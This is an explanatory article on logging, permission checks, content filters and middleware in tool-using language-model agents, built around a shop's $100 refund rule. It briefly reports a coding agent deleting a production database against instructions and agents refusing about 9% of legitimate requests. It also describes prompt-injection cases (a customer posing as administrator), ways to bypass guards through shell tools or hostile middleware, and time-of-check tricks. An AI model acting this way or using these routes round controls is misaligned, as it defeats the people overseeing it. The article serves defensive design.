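# Logging, permission checks and content filters in tool-using language model agents

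## How a tool-using agent works and why its safety controls cut across it

A tool-using agent is a language model inside a program, called the harness, that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the functions named in its output and returns the results. Companies use such agents to answer customers, edit code and run office systems, and they want familiar safeguards on them: logs of what happened, checks on whether an action is permitted, and filters for text that should not come in or go out. Each safeguard applies to more than one part of the agent. A log has to cover every function the agent can use, and so does a ban on leaking card numbers. Software engineers call such concerns cross-cutting, and they were arguing about where to put the code for them long before language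 models existed.

### One turn of the agent loop

For example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent with four tools, which are functions that the harness runs on request. One reads support tickets, one looks up orders, one issues refunds and one sends email. The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100. A customer reports that a $240 pair of headphones arrived broken.

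The harness starts by assembling the context, which is all the text the model will see on this pass: the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the conversation so far. The model then produces its output. An ordinary reply ends the loop. Otherwise, the output contains a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as the ticket reader with a ticket number. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The harness runs the function, adds the result (here the customer's complaint) to the context, and calls the model again. On the next pass the model requests the order, and the result includes the price. On the one after, it requests a refund of $240, and then an email to the customer. *Agent Loop*, in the documentation for the Strands Agents toolkit, describes the same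 cycle, in which each model output carries a "stop reason" that determines whether the harness runs a tool or finishes.

The refund is paid only when the harness acts on the request, and in a bare loop the harness passes the request to the payment service without checking it. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a paper on checking actions before they run, reports that many agent loops execute a call as soon as the model proposes it. An unauthorised change to a record can be harder to undo than a wrong sentence in a chat. But the harness is ordinary software, so a programmer can add code that checks the request first. This code can read the amount as a number, consult a database and decline to run the function. Programmers can also add code where the harness assembles the context, where the model's output arrives and where a tool's result comes back. Each of these four places is an interception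 point, where a control can observe, change or stop what happens next.

### The refund rule as an instruction

The easiest way to impose the $100 rule is to write it into the system prompt. *Securing AI agents*, a post by sasylabs, the developers of FORGE (a system that checks an agent's actions against the history of its run), uses the same rule to show three problems with this approach. The model follows the instructions less reliably as the conversation grows. The operator may fall back to a weaker model that handles nuance less well. A customer can also claim to be the system administrator, write that the earlier instructions no longer apply, and authorise a refund of $5,000.

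That last trick can work because the model receives the policy and the customer's message in one context. It interprets the message and decides whether the policy applies in a single pass, so the customer's words influence that decision. A conventional web shop avoids this problem because its authorisation code runs separately from the code that handles user input and consults stored records regardless of what users claim about themselves.

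Prompt injection is an attack in which the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, separates a direct form, in which the attacker types into the conversation, from an indirect form, in which the text sits in a document or tool result that the model reads later. A support agent faces both. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks for a brief summary of a ticket's status, and the ticket contains a customer comment claiming that a staff member had promised a full refund. Zhang tried 100 direct attack scripts on five models in ten service domains. Airline support was the most vulnerable domain, and the most consistently effective technique split an instruction into harmless-looking parts for the model to reassemble. The agents had no tools and Zhang scored only their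 first reply, so the results show what a model will promise, not whether an agent would actually pay out money.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent's actions violate policy. An attacker model wrote requests designed to elicit tool calls that broke one of ten kinds of policy, including spending limits and dual approval. Every violation used a tool the agent was entitled to use, so it could be identified only by the arguments, the resources or the circumstances. With no policy in its prompt, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, had no way of knowing the rules and carried out a violating call in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy in the prompt, the figure fell to between 13% and 15%, but the agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. The policies were synthetic and the requests hostile, so 13% is not a forecast for a shop's ordinary customers,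 but a shop with a public ticket form will receive some hostile requests.

An instruction can also fail without an attacker, because the fact it depends on is missing from the context. For example, a model told to wait for a manager's approval has to guess if it can't see the approval records. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that putting the policy in the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, still 122 out of 300. The effect varied widely by model, with the rate falling to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but staying at 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

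*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls rules that exist only as requests to the model "Pretty Please" enforcement. Its cautionary example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing. In the shop, an enforced rule is code in the harness that compares the requested amount with 100, checks for an approval if the amount is higher, and blocks the function if there is none. The wording of the ticket does not affect the comparison.

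The shop gains a different kind of assurance, which *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes as a guarantee that can be stated as a set of permitted actions, whatever the model does. In its experiments with real models behind an external monitor, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded with one small model and 12 of 156 with a larger one, and all of these belonged to a single task that the policy allowed. The model still affected how often attacks succeeded, but only within the set of permitted actions. Likewise, the refund check prevents an unapproved refund of $240 but not a foolish refund of $90.

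*SOCpilot* (2026) reports a similar pattern in security incident response. Models given identical policy text differed in how often they proposed actions that needed approval, and a deterministic check afterwards brought the rate close to zero for all of them. This drop is not very impressive, because the violations counted were breaches of approval rules that such a check can test directly, but it is still the result the shop wants for its own approval rule.

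The rule can still stay in the prompt. Baracaldo accepts a written policy as guidance and objects only to treating it as enforcement. A model with the rule in its prompt can request approval before it acts and so avoid a refusal.

### The refund rule as copied code

A developer will probably put the check at the top of the refund function. That works until the shop adds tools that issue store credit, cancel an order and repay the customer automatically, or make bulk refunds for product recalls. Each needs the same check. If a programmer leaves it out of one tool, no error appears, because the tool still works without it. When the shop raises the limit to $150, somebody has to find and change every copy. Logging has the same problem sooner, since it has to cover the order and email tools as well.

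*Aspect-Oriented Programming* (Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues, 1997) gives the general account of this problem. Programming languages let engineers divide a system into units of function, such as a bank account or an image filter, but some design decisions don't fit within those units. Two properties cross-cut each other when they "must compose differently and yet be coordinated", and the programmer then has to combine them by hand. The code for one decision ends up scattered over many units, and each unit's own code becomes tangled with code for other concerns. The paper's main example is an image-processing component that had to use memory economically. The clean version ran to 768 lines and was far too slow, while the efficient, hand-tangled version ran to 35,213. Kiczales and his colleagues then wrote the memory strategy separately and used a tool to merge it with the clean code. The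 resulting application came to 1,039 lines, plus 3,520 for the reusable merging tool, and was somewhat slower than the hand-tangled version but over 100 times faster than the clean one. Few systems will show savings like that, and a refund check is much simpler than memory optimisation. Error handling, which the paper also mentions, is closer to the situation in an agent, because supporting it well means making many small additions throughout a program.

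They called this kind of concern an aspect and the merging tool a weaver. *An Overview of AspectJ*, by Kiczales, Hilsdale and colleagues, describes an extension of Java built on the same idea and uses two more standard terms, pointcut and advice. All four terms also apply to the shop's agent.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Join point | A well-defined point in a program's execution where extra behaviour can attach | The moment the harness is about to run the refund tool for $240 |
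| Pointcut | A description that picks out a set of join points | "Any call to a tool that returns money to a customer" |
| Advice | The code that runs at those points | Read the amount; above $100, look for an approval; without one, refuse |
| Weaving | Binding the advice to every matching join point | The harness routes each matching call through the check |

An interception point in an agent is what aspect-oriented programming calls a join point. The benefit of the scheme comes mostly from the pointcut, which selects the join points where a rule applies. If the pointcut describes a class of tools, such as those that return money, the rule covers the store-credit tool as soon as somebody adds it with the right label. If it lists tools by name, somebody still has to remember to update the list for each new tool. The vocabulary has gone out of fashion, but the practice survives under other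 names, including middleware and hooks in current agent frameworks.

sasylabs goes further and presents FORGE's architecture as the principled answer to policy enforcement, where others might see one reasonable design among several. The aspect-oriented argument does not stretch that far. It supports stating the rule once, outside the prompt and outside the individual tools. It leaves open what language to write the rule in and how much of the run's history the check should consult.

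### What a check needs before anyone can rely on it

A check can sit in one tidy module and still be easy to get around. The usual standard here comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that some users would be hostile and would run programs of their own. It proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what that user may do. The panel set three requirements:

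- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- It must come into play on every access, without exception.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the program called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that limit suspended, so the register did not cover every access. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

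A careless agent design can repeat both failures. Suppose the shop guards the refund tool but also gives the agent a general tool for sending web requests. If that tool can reach the payment service, the agent can move the same money without passing the guard. And if the rule exists only in the prompt, the model itself is the monitor. Nobody can test a large neural network completely, and the text the model is checking can change the result of the check.

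Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) named the principle still called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means that every relevant action must be checked before it reaches the outside world. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, so a refund that the harness retries after a crash must be checked again. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering earlier decisions. If a manager withdraws an approval, the system must also discard any stored copy of it.

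In aspect-oriented terms, complete mediation requires the pointcut to match every action with outside effects. sasylabs splits the proof that a rule holds into two parts that engineers can tackle separately: that every such action goes through the monitor, and that the monitor's decision agrees with the policy. For the refund rule, the first part requires knowing every way the agent can move money, while the second is a few lines of code.

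Two other principles from Saltzer and Schroeder apply to those few lines. One is to base access on permission and refuse by default. Mistakes in rules that grant access tend to be reported because they block legitimate actions, while mistakes in rules that forbid access tend to let actions through unnoticed. So if the approvals database is down, the check should refuse the $240 refund, which engineers call failing closed. The other principle is separation of privilege, which requires two keys, as a bank deposit box does. The manager's approval is a second key only if the check reads it from a record that the agent cannot write. If the check accepts a note in the ticket saying "approved by manager", an agent that can edit tickets can approve its own refund.

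### Logs, permission checks and content filters

The three controls differ in what they receive and in how they can respond. A permission check receives a proposed action and the facts that the policy mentions. Shang and colleagues formally define a policy as a set of permitted tools, a set of permitted resources, and a set of conditions φ on the call's arguments and the current state s. A call breaks the policy if it uses a tool or touches a resource that is not permitted, or if any condition φ(args, s) is false. The shop's condition is that the amount is at most $100 or that s contains a manager's approval for this refund. The check can allow the call, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides.

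A log can record far more, including prompts, model outputs, tool calls, results and the decisions of the other controls, but it changes nothing at the time. AspectJ's kinds of advice differ in the same way. Advice that runs before or after a join point only adds to the normal computation, which is enough for logging. A permission check needs "around" advice, which can pre-empt the computation. Saltzer and Schroeder considered reliably recording breaches instead of preventing them, and noted that computer systems seldom did this. A clever intruder can repair the logical damage and alter the record too, whereas a forced filing cabinet stays visibly damaged. In the shop, a log would also come too late, because the manager would find the unapproved $240 the next morning, after the customer has it.

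A content filter takes in text or data and passes, edits or blocks it. It may use a fixed pattern, such as one that matches social security numbers, or a trained classifier, which Baracaldo considers appropriate for loosely defined targets such as hateful speech. The shop could filter incoming tickets for injected instructions and outgoing emails for card numbers. But such a filter checks only the text. A call to refund $240 on a valid order contains no suspicious words, and whether it is acceptable depends on an approval recorded elsewhere. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, rules meant to stop data leaks had a recall of only 0.37 to 0.44 because they fired almost exclusively on explicit visible cues. Conversely, a permission check that looks only at the recipient may rightly allow an email to the customer who opened the ticket but miss another customer's card number in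 the body.

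## From scattered checks to shared interception points

If the shop's developers copy the refund check into every tool that moves money, they produce the scattered code that Kiczales and his colleagues described in 1997. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, looked for the same pattern in ZeroClaw, a working open-source agent framework written in Rust. ZeroClaw connects models from more than 22 providers to 35 tools and 23 messaging channels. The last version studied had 200 source files and 135,651 lines of code.

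### Security code in half the files

Yu began with a goal model, a diagram that links each task a system performs to the functions it serves and to the qualities its owners want, such as security or low cost. Where a task serves a function and also affects a quality, a control will probably cut across the program. Yu found 28 such links. One task, calling the model provider, affected four qualities: security, cost, reliability and the ability to observe what the agent does. Yu then searched the source code of four successive versions for telltale words and function names (such as "allowed", "deny" and "secret" for security) and counted the files that contained them.

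Security code appeared in 104 of the 200 files and 23 of the 29 modules. Rate limiting appeared in only 29 files, but ZeroClaw had three separate rate limiters, each with its own error format. It also had three versions of the code that keeps the agent inside its workspace, so a programmer who fixed a hole in one could easily leave the other two vulnerable. Some shared modules existed, but most of the code bypassed them. Only 1 of the 17 files that dealt with human approvals was in the module for them, and 68 files wrote log messages directly although the framework had a common interface for reporting events.

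To show the alternative, Yu rebuilt the rate limiting of eight functions in a small test program. The scattered version took about 195 lines, while the new version took eight annotations, one-line labels above a function that make the compiler wrap it in shared code. The limiter came from an existing library, so this comparison excludes its code.

Yu read a sample of the matching files and found that 80% of the security matches were genuine, which reduces the count from 104 files to about 83. Only 32% of the workspace matches were genuine, which reduces 68 files to about 22. Yu's estimate that the same treatment would remove 2,100 to 2,700 lines across ZeroClaw is extrapolated from the rate-limiting example. The proportions stayed roughly stable as the code grew, which Yu takes as a sign that scattering is built into the architecture. However, all four versions date from a single week in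 February 2026, and ZeroClaw is only one framework. I would put more weight on the three rate limiters than on any of the counts, because readers can compare those files themselves.

An annotation is better than a copied check. Yu estimates that a new tool in ZeroClaw needs 12 to 15 lines of rate-limiting code before the change and one annotation after it. But a developer can still forget the annotation, and, as with a copied check, no error appears. To remove that risk, developers have to put the check at a point that every call already passes through.

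### One refund at five interception points

Suppose the refund function runs on a tool server, a separate program that offers functions to agents over the network. The agent's tool requests reach that server through a service called a gateway. A control could then act on the $240 refund at five points. The first two are inside the harness. One is the model call, where the harness sends the context and receives the output. The other is tool dispatch, where the harness runs the requested function and collects the result.

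| Interception point | What the refund looks like there | What a control there can stop | Who can switch the control off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | The ticket and instructions as text, then an output requesting a $240 refund | Text on its way to the model; output on its way to the rest of the harness | The agent's developers, and any code that runs in the harness's process |
| Tool dispatch | A function name, an amount of 240, an order number and the current session | The function before it starts; its result before the model reads it | The same people and code |
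| Gateway | A network request with the tool's name, its arguments and the caller's credentials | The request before it reaches the tool server | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Tool server | The same request, next to the order and payment records | The payment | Whoever runs the tool server, perhaps another company |
| Operating system | A process opening a connection to an address | The connection, a file access or a new process | The machine's administrator |

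A control at the model call has access to the most text. It can remove an injected instruction from the ticket before the model reads it, and it can check the model's output for the $240 request. But if the harness retries the refund after a crash, there is no model call, so the control doesn't run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes more generally that an agent bypasses a guard next to the model whenever a tool runs outside the guarded path.

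Tool dispatch is the natural place for the refund rule, since the amount arrives there as a number and the harness knows which customer's ticket is open. But a check there misses whatever the function does once it has started. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and identifies which of them a control covers in each of eight arrangements. A permission check in the harness covers five. It misses, among others, a tool's own code opening a file or network connection, a job handed to a scheduler, and a background process that keeps working after the tool has returned. If the shop gave its agent a tool for running shell commands, the check could inspect the command that starts a script but not the payment requests the script sends an hour later.

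A gateway receives the whole request in readable form, so it too can compare the amount with 100. However, it may not have information about the agent's task, or about the sentence in a customer's comment that led to the request. Its coverage depends heavily on the network around it. In the analysis by Toyoda and colleagues, a gateway for tool servers reached over the web covers one of the 15 routes. If the operator also sends the traffic of local tool servers through it, it covers three. Blocking all other outgoing connections closes off direct network access as well, but the network then blocks those requests without any policy examining them.

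A tool server can inspect every request it receives, whatever route the request took. It can look up the order, confirm that the headphones cost $240 and check whether they have already been refunded. But it protects only its own functions. A payment server cannot block an email that contains another customer's card number, and it can identify the employee or agent behind a request only if the credentials include that information.

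Operating system controls cover the most activity but in the least detail. In principle, a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers 13 of the 15 routes without any conditions. But it works with file paths, network addresses and process histories, so it can't distinguish an approved refund of $90 from an unapproved one of $240. It also picks up activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

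Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this analysis on running systems. They replayed 15 fixed actions through an agent harness, with no model involved, and compared each control's records with those of an independent sensor in the kernel. With both a permission check in the harness and a gateway, all seven tool calls went through a check, but the other eight actions (file writes, new processes, direct connections and access to credentials) took effect without one. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, did much worse than a control in the kernel could. It allowed six actions, blocked one and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because it had no hook for them. The test covered only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the others come from reasoning about the designs.

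Five of the routes escape every arrangement below the kernel. Adding a gateway to a permission check doesn't cover them and only gives the operator more information about calls that some control already covers. *Authorization Architectures* describes the same tension. A check near the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce, while a check near the resource has less information but more power. The paper recommends using several layers. For the shop, this would mean a refund check at dispatch or at the gateway, a second check on the tool server to confirm the final payment, and network limits that block any other access to the payment service.

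### The order of hooks in LangChain

Most frameworks offer the two points inside the harness through middleware, which is code that runs before, after or around each model or tool call. The programmer writes hooks, which are functions that the framework calls at named events. LangChain's *Custom middleware* defines six hooks. The framework calls `before_agent` and `after_agent` once per run, and `before_model` and `after_model` at every model call. `wrap_model_call` and `wrap_tool_call` run around each call and correspond to "around" advice in AspectJ.

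A wrap hook receives the request and a handler, the function that carries out the rest of the call. The hook normally calls the handler once, but it can call it several times to retry after an error, or not call it at all, in which case the tool does not run. The refund check therefore belongs in `wrap_tool_call`, where it can refuse a call by returning a message to the model without calling the handler.

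The programmer supplies middleware as a list, and its order determines what each layer receives. With a list of logger, filter and refund check, one pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. The `before_model` hooks run in list order: logger, filter, refund check.
2. The `wrap_model_call` hooks nest in the same order, with the logger outermost and the model at the centre.
3. The `after_model` hooks run in reverse: refund check, filter, logger.
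4. If the output contains a tool call, the `wrap_tool_call` hooks nest around the tool, again with the logger outermost.

A hook can also end the pass early. In one of LangChain's examples, a `before_model` hook counts the messages in the conversation and jumps to the end of the run when the count reaches 50.

The order of layers in the list can determine whether a retried refund is checked again. If the retry layer comes before the refund check, every new attempt passes through the check. If it comes after, the check runs only once, and the retry layer may then send the payment request three times. A manager who withdraws approval after the first attempt can't stop the second. Saltzer and Schroeder warned of this danger in remembering earlier decisions.

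A permission check should come last in LangChain's middleware list, right next to the tool, so that it examines the arguments the tool will actually get. If a refund check comes earlier, a later layer that converts currencies may rewrite the amount after the check has approved it. LangChain's advice to "place critical middleware first in the list" is therefore too simple for permission checks. A filter on text going into the model should also come last, because a later layer may add documents to the context. However, a filter that looks for card numbers in the model's reply should come first, because `after_model` hooks run in reverse order and its hook will then run last.

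The right position for a logger depends on which version of the input it should record. Microsoft explains in its framework's documentation that a logger that runs first records the raw input, while one that runs last records the input after other layers have changed it. The shop may want both records if it later has to work out which layer altered an amount.

Yu proposes a fixed order of eight steps for agents in production. The first three authenticate the caller, limit which files, commands and web domains the agent may use, and scan the input for injected instructions. The next three apply rate limits, enforce a budget for model usage, and protect against a failing provider. The last two are ordinary logging and metrics, followed by an audit trail that records every action for later review. This order makes sense because it avoids spending money on requests that the caller has no right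 to make.

If the layers nest as they do in LangChain, the last position is a bad one for the audit layer. When the second layer refuses a call, nothing inside it runs, so the audit trail contains only the calls that got through. Yet Yu includes detecting policy violations in the audit pattern, and pairs the pattern with the second step to log attempts to go out of bounds. The refusing layer could write its own record, but then every layer would need logging code again. An audit layer on the outside avoids this by recording the request on the way in and the refusal on the way out. Microsoft likewise recommends putting a good logger early in the chain.

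### Three kinds of middleware in Microsoft's framework

*Agent Middleware*, part of the Microsoft Agent Framework documentation, distinguishes middleware by what it surrounds. Agent middleware surrounds a whole run, from the customer's message to the final answer. Function middleware surrounds each tool call. Chat middleware surrounds each request to the model, including the requests that send tool results back. The $100 rule has to go into function middleware because the framework pays the refund through a tool call, after agent middleware can inspect the customer's message and before it can inspect the final answer.

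The framework also lets a developer register middleware for all runs of an agent or pass it in for a single run. The agent's layers always surround the run's layers. With agent middleware A1 and A2 and run middleware R1 and R2, the order is A1, A2, R1, R2, the agent itself, and then R2, R1, A2, A1 on the way back. Function and chat middleware follow the same principle. This order suits a company that wants a standard logger around everything, but it suits a standard refund check less well. Run middleware sits closer to the tool, and all layers share a context object that each may change, so R1 could raise the refund amount after A2 has approved it.

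In the Python version, a layer can block a call by not calling the next layer, or by setting a result and raising a termination error. The C# version has a flag that ends the whole cycle of tool calls, but Microsoft warns that this can leave the conversation with a tool call that has no result, and later runs may then be unable to use that conversation. For a refused refund, it seems better to return an ordinary refusal as the tool's result, so that the model can tell the customer that a manager has to approve the payment.

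Not every agent supports all three kinds of middleware. Microsoft's *Agent pipeline architecture* notes that some agents, such as the one for GitHub Copilot, connect to a remote service instead of using a local model client. These agents accept agent middleware but not chat-client middleware. In C#, function middleware also requires a particular kind of local client. A shop that replaced its refund agent with a remote one could therefore keep its logger but lose its refund check, even though both were previously in the same code.

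The C# version lets a programmer register one piece of middleware for both ordinary replies and streaming replies, which the customer sees appear piece by piece. Middleware registered this way can inspect or change the input but can't alter the output, so it can't remove card numbers from replies.

### What OpenAI's guardrails cover

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes three kinds of guardrails, or checks, in the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Each covers less than its name suggests. An input guardrail checks only what reaches the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail checks only the agent that writes the final answer. A tool guardrail covers only the function tools a developer has attached it to.

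Suppose the shop splits its work between a reception agent, which reads the customer's message, and a refund agent, which takes over the conversation and replies. The toolkit calls this transfer a handoff. An input guardrail on the refund agent never runs because that agent is not first, and an output guardrail on the reception agent never runs because that agent doesn't write the final reply. Even when both guardrails are on the right agents, neither checks the refund call made between the customer's message and the final reply.

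A tool guardrail on the refund function does examine the call. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the developer's guide for the JavaScript version, such a guardrail can run before and after the function. It can allow the call, reject it with a message while the run continues, or throw an error that halts the run. It applies to functions the developer defines with the toolkit's `tool()` command, but not to tools that OpenAI hosts or to three built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files.

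A later version of the guide describes two more gaps. A handoff looks like a function tool to the model but runs through separate code, so tool guardrails do not apply to it. When a developer wraps one agent as a tool for another, that tool currently has no direct setting for guardrails. Arcjet, a company that sells checks for use with this toolkit, read OpenAI's documentation in September 2026 and reports that developers can also configure tool guardrails to cover tools from local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Hosted MCP tools are still not covered.

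The shell tool is the most serious of these exceptions. The agent may be able to use it, or a general tool for web requests, to reach the payment service without going through the refund function's guardrail.

For workflows in which one agent manages others, OpenAI tells developers not to rely on input and output guardrails alone and to put validation next to the tool that has the outside effect. Its human approvals depend less on how the agents are arranged. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, and the run pauses whenever a model requests that tool, even after a handoff or inside a nested agent. The application can store the paused run and resume it once a person has decided. Another limitation of input guardrails is that, by default, they run in parallel with the agent they are meant to protect.

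### Middleware in the process or a gateway outside it

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues for using a gateway and describes his company's own product. He argues that people want agents because agents find ways around obstacles, which makes it hard to guarantee anything by shaping what an agent thinks. The operator should therefore put the agent in a closed environment whose only opening is the gateway, and enforce the policy there. The environment blocks network traffic to any other destination, so the agent cannot bypass the gateway.

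This meets two of Anderson's requirements better than middleware does. The policy runs in a different process from the agent, so code that takes over the harness cannot rewrite it. The gateway also covers every outgoing call as long as the network block holds, but without the block it is the arrangement that covered one route in 15.

Brooker's example policy permits the refund tool only if the caller is the refund agent and the amount is below $500. It doesn't enforce the rule he uses to motivate it, that a refund may not exceed the purchase price and each order gets only one. To enforce that rule, the gateway would need the purchase price from the order records and a history of earlier refunds. The policy uses neither, so it would let the agent refund $499 on a pair of $20 earphones.

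Middleware has better access to such facts because it runs inside the application, next to the session, the customer's identity and the list of earlier calls. It also covers tools that work entirely in the harness's memory and send nothing over a network. Neither a gateway nor the kernel has anything to inspect when such a tool runs.

In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) compared the options on Oathpost, a system Shaw built. Its policy sits in a single decision service, which four front ends query: a wrapper around each tool in the agent's process, a gateway in front of an MCP server, a proxy for the agent's web traffic, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Shaw sent the same test cases through all four. On one laptop, the median time to get a decision was 39.5 milliseconds for the wrapper and 91.8 for the gateway. The extra 50 milliseconds or so hardly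 matters next to a model call that takes seconds, so speed is a weak reason to avoid a gateway.

Shaw's more interesting question was whether the same policy means the same thing at each point. In 1,865 comparisons with the wrapper, the other three front ends produced identical decisions, reasons and records every time. Those comparisons include only the cases that a front end could express, and many cases dropped out:

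| Front end | Test cases it could not carry, out of 1,540 | Of these, due to how the tests drove it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 1,195 | 878 |
| Coding agent's hook | 1,188 | 857 |
| Web proxy | 367 | 0 |

The test set-up causes much of the gap for the first two, as the last column shows. The rest reflects real differences. For instance, none of the three passes on when a credential expires, so a rule about expired credentials lacks the information it needs. The wrapper has its own limitation because it receives the tool's arguments but not the network destination.

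Shaw found a worse problem in how the decision service treats missing information. An operator might allow the agent to contact only a short list of web addresses. If a call arrives through a gateway that has no setting for destinations, the service marks the rule as "not applicable" and allows the call. The operator believes the allow-list is in force, and only the decision record shows that it was not applied. Under the principle of refusing by default, a missing destination should have blocked the call. The tests also exposed a defect in the hook, which did not call the decision service when a call contained one unusual kind of number. Depending on a setting, the hook then either refused the call or failed to stop it, with no decision record in either case.

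All of this comes from one system, and its builder wrote the tests. But the design suggests that the shop can use both middleware and a gateway, with both consulting a single decision service that holds the refund rule. The developers can then change the limit in one place, though they still have to test that each front end delivers the facts the rule uses.

### Who may install middleware

Middleware that makes it easy to add a control to every tool call also makes it easy to add code that interferes with that control. Aspect-oriented programmers met this problem early. *Secure and Modular Access Control with Aspects* (Toledo and Tanter, 2013) repeats a short attack on Java programs that De Borger and colleagues had published. Without changing the access-control code or the policy, the attacker writes an aspect with empty advice and a pointcut that matches every method of Java's security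 manager whose name starts with "check". Whenever the program calls one of these methods to check whether an action is permitted, the empty advice runs instead, and the action goes ahead without an error.

Agent middleware can be exploited in similar ways. Microsoft's function middleware receives a context object containing the function, its arguments and its result. An outer layer could call the refund function directly, skipping the refund check that sits between them. An inner layer could change the amount after the check has run. Putting the check next to the tool therefore protects the shop from careless middleware, such as the currency converter, but not from hostile middleware.

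People other than the agent's authors sometimes install middleware. In Microsoft's Python version, a context provider, which supplies the model with information such as memories or retrieved documents, can attach function middleware to a run. The shop might install a context provider to help the agent remember returning customers, without anyone expecting it to affect refunds.

Toledo and Tanter wanted to run untrusted aspects without letting them disable access control. Their method sorts aspects into trusted and untrusted, and keeps a set of protected aspects that includes the access-control code. It then attaches one special aspect to everything untrusted. If an untrusted aspect would match an event that occurs while protected code is running, the special aspect makes the match fail, so the untrusted advice does not run. The special aspect is also in the protected set, so the same mechanism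 protects it. Trusted aspects can still attach anywhere. Toledo and Tanter proved that this works in a small formal language modelled on JavaScript.

The proof depends on conditions that an agent framework would also have to meet. The attacker must not be able to change the list of who is trusted, the access-control components or the weaver that attaches the aspects. The aspect that installs the restrictions must also reach every new object before any other code does. Toledo and Tanter found that they could not let programmers choose the precedence of aspects, as some aspect languages do, because other code might then reach an object before its restrictions are installed. A language that lets programmers remove aspects must also guarantee that nobody removes this one. LangChain's list and Microsoft's two scopes establish an order, but that alone doesn't stop one layer from changing what another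 has checked, and plug-ins that load during a run may change the order too.

They also describe an attack that needs no hostile aspect. The destination of a network request can be an object that returns a permitted address the first time it is read, during the check, and a malicious address the second time, when the program opens the connection. An agent can prevent this by converting the arguments to plain values once, checking those values and passing the same ones to the tool.

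I know of no reason to think that ordinary agent plug-ins are full of such tricks, and a small shop will not build a formal system to stop them. It can treat permission to install middleware as equivalent to permission to change the refund rule, and review new packages accordingly. It can also keep the monetary limit at the gateway or on the tool server, where a plug-in in the harness cannot rewrite the code that enforces the limit and can only send requests for that code to check.

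## Permission checks on a single tool call

The simplest permission check evaluates each tool call on its own. It takes the caller's identity, the tool's name, the arguments and a set of rules, then allows the call, denies it or asks a person to decide. It keeps no record of earlier calls, so if it allows one $90 refund on an order, it would allow three in a row. Preventing the repeated refunds requires a rule that depends on the history of the run.

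Many agents lack permission checks on individual tool calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes which tools an agent may use from whether it may make a particular call with particular values, two questions that developers tend to merge. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of the agent frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex and of the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none compared the values in a call with a policy before running it. They may reject a refund whose amount is a word, but they accept any number and any well-formed account.

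Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, allows a call only if it meets four conditions. The policy must list the tool. Restricted arguments, such as the account that receives a payout, must be on an approved list. Any amount of money must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling. If the policy requires it, the call must also include a key that stops the same request from running twice. ScopeGate refuses all other calls, including any that cause an error in the check itself. An early version wrongly accepted "not a number", a special value computers use for undefined results, as an amount of money. The check tested only whether the amount was above the ceiling, and this value is neither above nor below any number. The corrected version blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals.

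### Deny, then ask, then allow

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a much more elaborate check. The agent runs on a developer's computer, where it edits files and runs commands through a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. In Anthropic's documentation, a permission rule consists of a tool name and, optionally, a pattern in parentheses. For example, `Bash(git push *)` covers shell commands that start with "git push", where Bash is the shell tool and the asterisk stands for any text. The harness enforces these rules regardless of the prompt.

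Every rule belongs to a deny, ask or allow list. Claude Code checks the lists in that order and applies the first rule that matches. A rule's specificity makes no difference, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule.

Suppose the shop's developers use Claude Code to maintain the refund software. They want to keep it out of the company's cloud account and to confirm every upload of code, so they write these rules:

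- Deny: `Bash(aws *)`
- Ask: `Bash(git push *)`
- Allow: `Bash(npm test *)`, `Bash(git push origin docs)`, `Bash(aws s3 ls)`

| Command the model requests | Lists with a matching rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` (run the tests) | Allow | Runs without a prompt |
| `git push origin docs` (upload the documentation) | Ask, allow | Claude Code asks the developer |
| `aws s3 ls` (list the cloud storage) | Deny, allow | Blocked |

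The last two allow rules have no effect. A developer who wants the agent to list the cloud storage has to replace the broad deny rule with narrower ones. If the model joins several commands on one line, Claude Code checks each command. It blocks the whole line if any command is denied, and runs the line without a prompt only if every command is allowed to run without one.

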